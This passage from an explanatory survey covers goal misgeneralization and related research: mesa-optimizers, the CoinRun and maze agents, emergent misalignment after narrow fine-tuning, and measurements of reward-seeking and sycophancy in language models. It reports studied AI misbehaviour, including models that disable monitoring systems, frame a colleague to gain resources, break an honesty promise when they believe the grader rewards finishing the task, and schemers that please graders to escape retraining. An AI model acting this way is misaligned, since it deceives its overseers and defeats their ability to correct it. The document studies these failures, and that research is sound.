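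Underdetermination does not fully explain a particular failure, because it applies equally to successes. Any finite training set fits some rules that go wrong elsewhere, even when the system trained on it generalizes as its designers intended. The network that learned to add four-digit numbers could have learned any of an enormous number of other rules from the same data. To explain why one agent learned the wrong goal and another learned the right one, we need to know their inductive biases.

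The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues offers one way to find out. Their 50 copies differed widely on pixelated photographs but very little on overly bright ones, so training must have constrained how the network handled brightness much more tightly than how it handled pixelation. Developers could train several copies of an agent in the same way and look for situations where they behave differently. Each disagreement would show something that training had left open, and the developers could then add examples to settle it.

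This method fails when the bias consistently favors an unintended rule, because every copy will learn that rule and the copies will agree. A learner that considers only single-feature rules will conclude that all hot oatmeal is tasty, however many times someone retrains it on the same five bowls. To discover the mistake, someone has to think that smell might matter and test a hot bowl that smells. Likewise, an agent's developers have to think of an unintended goal before they can build a situation that distinguishes it from the intended one.

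## Goal misgeneralization

Alignment researchers described agents with unintended goals years before anyone built one to demonstrate the problem. The idea grew partly out of a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes, but people mostly pursue things like food, love and company, and some decide not to have children. By 2016 Yudkowsky and others were using the term "optimization daemons" to discuss whether training could likewise produce a machine with its own goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) thought this term misleading and offered a more precise account.

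### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it, not the cap, did the searching.

Training is an optimizer, since it searches for network weights that earn a high reward. If the network it finds also searches, for example through possible plans, there are two optimizers and two objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a "mesa-optimizer", after a Greek word for "below". Training selects the network for its behavior, so the network's own objective only has to produce good behavior in the training situations. "Inner alignment" is the problem of making that objective match the reward, and "outer alignment" is the problem of making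 the reward match what the designers want. A failure of outer alignment is misspecification.

The paper's example is an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other, red objects, the agent might navigate skillfully to the red objects. In the paper's words, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

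A simple model suggests when training would favor a network that searches. Let P be the total selection effort of training, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible policies, and let N be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. A network whose own search contributes x halvings in each situation costs training f(x) to find. The total effort that benefits each situation is

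(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and finding a search worth 50 halvings uses up 600 of it. With 10 situations, each gets 100 halvings without search and 40 + 50 = 90 with it, so training should favor a network without search. With 100 situations, each gets 10 without search and 4 + 50 = 54 with it, so search is much better. Varied training, which people use to make agents competent in new situations, may therefore also favor agents that pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they describe their work overall as speculative.

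"Risks from Learned Optimization" explains why a network's objective might be a substitute for the reward. If people cared only about passing on their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that this slightly reduced its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than feeling pain. Training can similarly save an agent computation by giving it a goal that is easy to pursue and usually leads to reward. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to fill its vacuum with dust would clean floors well, but if it found a potted plant, it would vacuum up the soil too.

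### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

Vladimir Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short post that grew out of the same project, simplified the idea. Researchers usually measure robustness, how well a system holds up in new situations, with a single number. Mikulik proposed two, one for capabilities and one for alignment. On this view, making a system more robust can be harmful, because if its objective won't hold up in a new situation, its developers may prefer it to become totally confused. Mikulik admitted that the single number is easy to calculate and that there was no obvious way to measure either of his two.

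In 2020 Hubinger used the term "objective robustness" for the second dimension. Langosco and colleagues called their coin agent's behavior an "objective robustness failure" in an early version of their paper. They later adopted Rohin Shah's suggested term, "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with misspecification.

The term "goal misgeneralization" also dropped the condition that a network must search internally. Hubinger et al.'s account applies only to networks that do, but they admitted that it would be hard to tell whether a given network does. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both hold that a network can pursue the wrong goal without internal search, so they define goals by behavior.

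### Two formal definitions

Langosco and colleagues' definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. On one, it is an "agent" that acts to obtain some reward. On the other, it is a "device" that merely reacts to what it observes. The probability of a path τ under each explanation is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over all the rewards R the agent might be pursuing, and the second over all possible devices d. The η terms are the probabilities of each reward and device before anyone has seen the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device.

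Suppose a robot on a grid of 400 squares reaches one of them in ten moves by the only shortest route. If the robot is an agent that never makes a mistake, and every square is equally likely to be its goal, the path has a probability of 1/400. If it is a device that sees something different at each step and is equally likely to react with any of four moves, the probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The robot counts as an agent because the path is much more probable for an agent than for a device.

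The researchers checked the definition with scripted paths on a small grid. For a path that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorized route, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a plausible goal for each of their video game agents. This leaves some doubt about whether the coin agent had a goal, because a device with the reflex "keep moving right" could behave the same way.

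Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions that must hold in the new situation. First, the system must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training or a different prompt would make it do the task well. Second, without either change, its behavior must fit some other goal and not the intended one.

The two definitions classify an agent that lacks a necessary skill differently. For example, an agent might recognize a coin only when the coin is next to a wall, and run to the end of the level whenever it sees no coin. Its goal has misgeneralized under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because its behavior is goal-directed but earns little reward. Shah and colleagues' definition classifies this as a failure of capability, because someone would first have to teach the agent to recognize coins away from walls.

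Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems that don't use reinforcement learning or even neural networks. In one of their examples, a program learns to book flights by using Alice's past choices to weight three features. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night, but the program learns +1, −5 and +2.

| Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the program's weights |
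|---|---|---|
| Nonstop, at night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the nonstop flight first, so this choice doesn't reveal the error. But if the program chooses between a nonstop day flight that costs 3 and a nonstop night flight that costs 9, it will book the night flight. It is capable of choosing correctly, since changing two numbers would correct the error.

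### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The coin agent played CoinRun, where it had to avoid enemies and obstacles and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and could then cross levels it had never seen.

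When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomization helped further. The original levels had varied a great deal, but not in the coin's position, which was what separated the two goals. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training method and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

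The two groups' results differ slightly on whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. Shah and colleagues' version earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it evidently collected coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

A further test showed that "reach the end of the level" only approximated what the agent had learned. The agent was trained using a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, and an actor, which chooses moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic's estimate was highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the positions the critic rated highest, it would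 have stopped at the wall. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, which showed that the actor and critic had learned different wrong rules from the same correct reward.

In a maze game, the agent was a mouse that had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. It still favored the corner after training with the cheese anywhere in a small region nearby, even though going to the corner did not always work in that training.

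Another version tested color against shape. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys because it came across them more often than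 rewards.

### Failures that nobody planted

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce the failure. The sphere-visiting agent that followed a misleading partner is stronger evidence that the failure can arise in ordinary research, because another team had trained that agent to study how agents learn from one another. In that training, the partner sometimes left partway through, so the agent had to remember the correct order. The agent also had to predict where the partner was, as a secondary task, but it was never rewarded for following it.

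Another example from Shah and colleagues shows that an agent can itself create the unfamiliar situation in which it fails. The agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, it destroyed the monsters and then went on collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained in 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

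In the other example, an agent earned a reward for cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first it was so clumsy that cutting faster was always better. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, until further training taught it to cut fewer. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down, and no further training could have helped.

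Their language-model example used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The prompt contained ten conversations in which a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the model asked what each unknown was before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. The example meets their definition, since Gopher could do the arithmetic, but describing the behavior as a goal adds little to saying that Gopher copied a pattern too closely.

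"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" treats InstructGPT as a less certain example. OpenAI used human feedback to train the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training included few harmful requests, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. In that case, the feedback was at fault and the example is one of misspecification.

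### Training on one goal after another

These experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens, but not which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this systematically by training 108 agents to find colored shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first.

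The agents had fairly consistent preferences among these objects, even though training had given them no reason to and they had never encountered many of the objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often than the other.

Goals from the first stage usually survived the second. If both goals were red, the agent came to value red even more and the new shape less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's worth is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed target. In a simplified version in which every feature is equally easy to learn and the target is 4, the results are:

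| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage starts, so red and diamond gain only 1 each before their combined value reaches the target. The agent then values a red cross at 5 and a red diamond at 4. If offered both, it would choose the cross about 73% of the time, even though it was most recently trained to find the diamond.

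The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and allows the agent to confuse one feature with another. It was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages well. But a rival model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the simplified example suggests.

Brown and Young's agents mostly chose objects by shape, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent chose by color. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks, but the maze agent's network was also convolutional, so that tendency can't be the whole explanation. The particular objects may matter, since Langosco and colleagues tested only one pair. Brown and Young used a single type of network and trained each agent only once, and their mazes are far simpler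 than anything a commercial AI system handles.

### Whether behavior can reveal a goal

All of this research assumes that an observer can separate what an agent is trying to do from how well it does it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone never settles this, as with the chess player who may be losing on purpose. They describe a policy as the result of applying a planner, which turns goals into actions, to a reward. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy. The coin agent's behavior, for example, fits all of these explanations:

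| Goal | Planning |
|---|---|
| Reach the end of the level | Good |
| Reach the coin | Poor, because the agent goes to where coins used to be |
| Make exactly the moves it makes | Perfect |
| None | Absent, because the agent would make the same moves whatever its goal |
| Avoid the moves it makes | As bad as possible |

Under the first explanation, the goal has misgeneralized, and under the second, the agent is incompetent. The last three seem absurd, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out, because a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more instructions to express any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is more complicated, because it has to specify all of that person's biases. This part of their argument is weaker for an agent in a simple game, which may have few biases to describe.

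They conclude that people who judge one another's goals must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A reader of *2-D Robustness* went further and asked what use the two dimensions were if nobody could separate them. Another replied that the result only rules out separating them from behavior alone, and that researchers can also retrain a system or change its prompt.

This is a good reply, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the agent does in every situation but can't alter the agent. If a coin agent learned to collect coins after a few minutes of further training, it presumably had the necessary skills already. Shah and colleagues build this test into their definition. But the test itself assumes that quick learning reveals an existing ability, and there is no obvious point at which learning stops being quick.

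The distinction between capability and goal is also clearer in some systems than in others. The same readers discussed an image classifier that misidentifies a picture of a panda. One called this a failure of capability, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". They found no principled answer. Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because the two are easier to separate there. Capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward.

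### Whether the learner made a mistake

The CoinRun agent, like the network that the Dreyfus brothers described, extended one of the rules that fit its training, so it is hard to find the error that the word "misgeneralization" implies. Langosco and colleagues nearly concede this about the yellow gem, which they call a case of goal misgeneralization "if" the agent was supposed to collect lines. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same behavior would have been a success. Brown and Young use the neutral term "goal generalisation" for the broader question they study, and none of their agents' choices between unfamiliar objects was right or wrong.

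In other cases, however, training did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agents that hoarded keys and shields had never earned a reward for either, and a learner that kept track of what produced its rewards could have known that they were only a means. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the agent's reward depends on the lamp. An agent that likes pressing the button behaves exactly like one that likes the light, so training can't favor either. But the reward arrives when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the press, and this timing shows that the light is what matters.

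"Goal misgeneralization" covers two problems with different remedies. When the training data fit both the intended goal and the learned one, as in CoinRun, developers need more varied data or a learner with a different bias. When the data distinguish the two goals but both lead to the same behavior, a method that examines how the agent represents its reward might also help. Calling either problem "misgeneralization" compares the result with what the designers intended. That is reasonable for people affected by the result, but it doesn't explain why the agent learned what it did.

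### When greater competence does harm

The sphere-visiting agent, which loses points for mistakes, is better evidence than CoinRun that a capable agent with the wrong goal is worse than an incompetent one. CoinRun doesn't show this because its lowest possible score is zero, so an agent that skillfully runs past the coin scores no lower than one that falls into a pit.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which better knowledge alone would turn good behavior into bad. A cleaning robot has the goal of reducing the amount of matter in existence, and it cleans well because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. If it learned more physics, it would stop cleaning and look for a better way to achieve its goal.

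*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that an agent with a biased estimate of reward could do more harm as its predictions improve. It adds that a capable system might also find ways around its own good goals. For example, a system might learn to value both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, then the more widely it searches for ways to make money, the more likely it is to find one that it considers honest and we don't. The paper also rejects the hope that a very capable system would adopt its developers' goals once it understood them, because the system's goals come from training, which favors whatever has consistently gone along with reward, and not from the system's own choice.

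Greater capability can also help. Larger models and broader training often make systems more robust, and Shah and colleagues list both as possible remedies. They add that a system can deceive its developers only if it knows they would object to its actions, so methods that detect this knowledge inside the system might work best on the most dangerous cases. Whether greater capability makes a system safer depends on whether its goals improve too. None of these experiments measured that in a system close to the current leading models.

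### What the founding papers cite

The reference lists of the three main papers show which earlier explanations of failure their writers consciously used.

| Earlier tradition | Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | Langosco and colleagues (2022) | Shah and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems and common sense | None | None | None |
| The frame problem | None | None | None |
| The 1980s debate over neural networks | None | None | None |
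| Statistical learning theory | None | None | A 2014 textbook |
| Distribution shift | A 2016 paper | Work from 2009 on | A 2016 paper |
| Shortcuts and underspecification | None | Two 2020 papers | One 2020 paper |
| Inductive bias in deep learning | A 2019 paper | The same 2019 paper | Papers from 2016 on |
| Uncertainty about rewards | Papers from 2016 and 2017 | Papers from 2016 and 2017 | Papers from 2016 and 2017 |

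Hubinger and colleagues cite 35 works, the oldest of which is a 1997 article on a puzzle in game theory. The oldest work Langosco and colleagues cite is from 1956, but they cite it only for the algorithm that generates their mazes. The oldest work Shah and colleagues cite is Dennett's 1987 book on the intentional stance. None of the three reference lists includes McCarthy, Minsky, Fodor, Dreyfus, Goodman, Mitchell or Vapnik.

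Almost all the documented borrowing is therefore from recent machine learning. Langosco and colleagues use D'Amour and colleagues' term "underspecification" to explain why their agents fail, and cite Geirhos and colleagues for the idea that networks rely on shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues compare their problem to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. The comparison with evolution also has a source in machine learning. Langosco and colleagues credit it to the computer scientist Satinder Singh and colleagues, along with the 2010 observation that an agent with limited experience or computing power can earn more of the true reward if it trains on a substitute reward.

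Shah and Krakovna knew the frame problem from their research on side effects, so they probably left it out of the 2022 paper because it was irrelevant to a failure that occurs when the reward is correct.

Some older ideas are only a few citations away from alignment papers. Hubinger and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who compare their result with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem and with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts alone. Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues, whose source for the tank story quotes the Dreyfus brothers. Alignment researchers could have found the older arguments by following these citations, but the citations don't show that anyone did.

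## How traits and goals generalize in language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model on one kind of task usually want it to handle new cases of that task without changing its behavior elsewhere. Earlier researchers mostly worried that networks would generalize too little. Marcus's network learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones, and Lake and Baroni's networks learned the command "jump" but could not carry out "jump twice". There were exceptions, such as the past-tense model that for a while produced "bringed". In language models, generalizing too broadly has become at least as serious a concern.

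### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models on insecure code, which has flaws that an attacker could exploit. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even to ordinary remarks such as "I am bored". This is called emergent misalignment. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), such a model may endorse harmful ideologies, give manipulative advice or behave deceptively.

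The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions. A second model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30% for alignment and above 50% for coherence. The coherence requirement excludes models that fine-tuning has merely made incoherent, much as Shah and colleagues distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skills.

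Tagade and colleagues combined this test with three others, which measured whether a model gives untruthful answers, whether it tries to disable the systems that monitor it, and whether it tries to frame a human colleague to gain control of a company's resources. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.49 afterwards. The fine-tuning examples expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences. They did not involve code and had no obvious connection to the behaviors tested.

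In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took chemistry questions that people had posted online and trained models on either the most upvoted or most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training of any kind. Qi and colleagues similarly found that training a model on harmless instructions weakened its refusals.

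*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) described a wider pattern in which training a model on examples of narrow behavior changed its behavior more broadly. Emergent misalignment would then be one case of a general tendency for models to pick up broad habits from narrow examples.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Interference, the old explanation for forgetting, partly explains why fine-tuning can make models misaligned. If fine-tuning overwrites safety training, a model should answer as it did before that training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing misaligned models with the original models, which had only learned to predict text. Questions that drew worse answers from one tended to draw worse answers from the other, but the correlation was only about 0.3, so the original models' scores explained roughly 9% of the variation between questions.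 The typical scores also usually differed, so the misaligned models had not simply reverted to an earlier state.

The safety training had not disappeared either. When Tagade and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 further examples, its average score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. Correct medical or financial advice had this effect, and so did general-knowledge questions, which have no obvious connection to good conduct. Hetherington and Seidenberg had seen a similarly quick recovery in much smaller networks.

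A more popular explanation is that the model adopts a persona. Language models learn from text that includes many malicious characters, and fine-tuning on bad behavior may make the model more likely to answer as one of them. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled emergent misalignment, and they called it a toxic persona. Another group found that models trained on different harmful datasets had much the same internal representation of misalignment.

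Tagade and colleagues think that fine-tuning destabilizes the model's usual character instead of giving it a coherent evil one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times, and most gave dozens of different answers. When shown two summaries of an article, nearly all of the models also did little better than chance at picking out their own. Training a model on this task with random labels made its misalignment worse. These results suggest that fine-tuning does more than exchange one steady character for another. But a model can be confused about who made it and still behave badly in a consistent way. GPT-4.1 also mostly kept its identity after training on insecure code, unless the researchers asked it to answer as a Python string.

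Neither explanation accounts for why training should change the model's whole character when it could have changed only the way it writes code. Underdetermination helps explain this, since the examples of insecure code fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "behave badly". Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training reaches the general rule more easily than the narrow one, and that the general rule is more stable. Mitchell would have called this tendency toward the general rule a bias. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for the size of the training steps to find a narrower solution, but none produced a model that had learned its task equally well and was much less misaligned elsewhere.

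A remedy called inoculation prompting supports this account. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and remove it after training. The bad behavior then fits a third rule, "behave badly when told to", so the model can learn the examples with less change to its default behavior. The method reduces misalignment considerably, though some of it returns when a later instruction resembles the one used in training.

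The other old diagnoses explain this failure less well. Missing knowledge cannot be the cause. If the persona explanation is right, the failure depends on knowledge, because a model that had never read about malicious people could not imitate them. Overfitting would make a model worse at new examples of the task it was trained on, but here the training changes how the model behaves on other tasks. The theory of distribution shift allows for bad answers to questions so unlike the training data, but it doesn't explain why the answers become malicious instead of merely poor.

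The effect is still hard to predict, even though its cause is known in outline. Tagade and colleagues also gave models good training before the bad. Training models to recognize their own writing protected them most consistently. Training on correct financial advice before risky financial advice left one model more misaligned than training on the risky advice alone, even though correct advice seems the natural remedy.

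### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning raises the question of goals more directly. Much of a language model's training now consists of tasks scored by an automated grader, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper introduces the problem with the coin agent of Langosco and colleagues, so its borrowing from the work on goal misgeneralization is documented.

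As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as a fact. They did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test.

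In a first attempt, the documents covered only one party's preference, and the results were ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The final method therefore sets the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f while users prefer the alternative, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

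gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each version.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

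| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Its behavior changed because it learned that honesty would be rewarded. Its honesty in the second column is therefore not very reassuring, since it lasted only as long as the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

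Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to anything they read.

The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and all the versions came from one model's training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result during a training course. The replication used versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and it did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

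Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. As with insecure code, training on a narrow task had changed the model's behavior outside that task.

Underdetermination would have predicted that reward-seeking was possible. Friedl and colleagues' example of an AI that learns to predict an engineer's opinion of code is nearly the same case. But underdetermination does not predict that the tendency would grow during training. Interference doesn't fit well, because the change was specific to the grader. Overfitting doesn't fit at all, because pleasing the grader works on any new task that has a grader. Missing knowledge, which was McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN, is almost the reverse of what happened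 here, because a model has to understand its own situation quite well before it can seek reward.

Distribution shift is also involved. The coin agent failed when someone moved the coin, but a reward-seeker can change its behavior when only its beliefs about the grader have changed. A developer who tests a reward-seeker on unfamiliar tasks may see nothing wrong, as long as the model thinks a grader is watching and correctly guesses what the grader wants.

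Even a large gap does not fully identify the model's goal. The model might want reward for its own sake, or it might please the grader to protect some other goal from retraining, as Carlsmith's schemers do. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

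### How traits spread without being rewarded

A model can also acquire a trait that the grader ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this with mate choice in the long-tailed widowbird. In a 1982 experiment, a researcher glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and these males attracted more mates, although the longer tails did not help them hold their territories. Soubki and colleagues suggest that females prefer long tails because such tails usually accompany other signs of fitness.

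They show that reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that is visible in a model's answers, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and w is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers that show more of the trait tend to gain probability.

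Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint from the user, and only correct answers earn reward. At first, half of its answers match the hint. Three quarters of the matching answers are correct, compared with one quarter of the others. A training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.1 and of wrong ones by 0.9.

| Answer | Share before | w | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
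| Matches the hint, correct | 37.5% | 1.1 | 41.25% |
| Matches the hint, wrong | 12.5% | 0.9 | 11.25% |
| Differs from the hint, correct | 12.5% | 1.1 | 13.75% |
| Differs from the hint, wrong | 37.5% | 0.9 | 33.75% |

The share of answers that match the hint rises from 50% to 52.5%, an increase equal to the covariance of 0.025. The reward did not depend on the hint, but agreeing with the user became more common because it tended to accompany correct answers. If the hints had usually been wrong, agreement could have become less common.

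Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on questions of this kind, with hints that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. They measured sycophancy by how far a wrong hint pulled the model's answers toward it. The equation closely tracked the changes in sycophancy, but it is true by definition, so the experiment mainly showed that one can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. Calculating w also requires the model from after a training step, so developers can use the equation to identify a trait that is spreading, but not to predict which traits will accompany reward.

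The tank story already contained the main idea, that a learner picks up whatever happens to go along with the right answer. Similarly, Brown and Young's agents came to value red because the objects they were rewarded for finding were red. The newer work adds a way to measure this process as it happens. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers also need better words for what training selects. He proposes "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. These patterns can be much smaller than goals, and they may gain or lose influence during training.

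Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which the selection is easy to observe. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions correctly when they were labeled A and refused the same questions when they were labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B.

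The model could still answer the same questions under the other label, so it had not lost the knowledge, even though its scores alone look like the forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's network. Training had selected one of two existing characters, and how that character answered questions labeled B did not affect the selection.

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove two results about a simplified version of this process. First, the characters that earn the most reward in training eventually displace all the others. Second, if several characters tie for the most reward, whichever of them was most common at the start becomes more common relative to the others in the tie. Underdetermination leaves open how a learner chooses between rules that do equally well, and the second result gives one answer, which is that a small initial preference is enough in this simplified setting.

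In another of their experiments, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and then training on 2026 tasks still didn't help with 2027. If developers kept correcting such a model, each year's corrections wouldn't carry over to the next year's tasks. The researchers built these characters into their models, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common.

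### Whether varied training helps

Developers often respond to a failure of generalization by making training more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others from several AI laboratories and research groups, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, which could be a drawback of this approach.

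Suppose a developer can give a model 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among tasks. With 10 tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate trick for every task. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only 10 attempts at each, so a trick that works on a single task gets very little practice, while a strategy that works on every task can still improve with all 10,000 attempts. Hubinger and colleagues had used a similar calculation to argue that varied training favors networks that search for plans.

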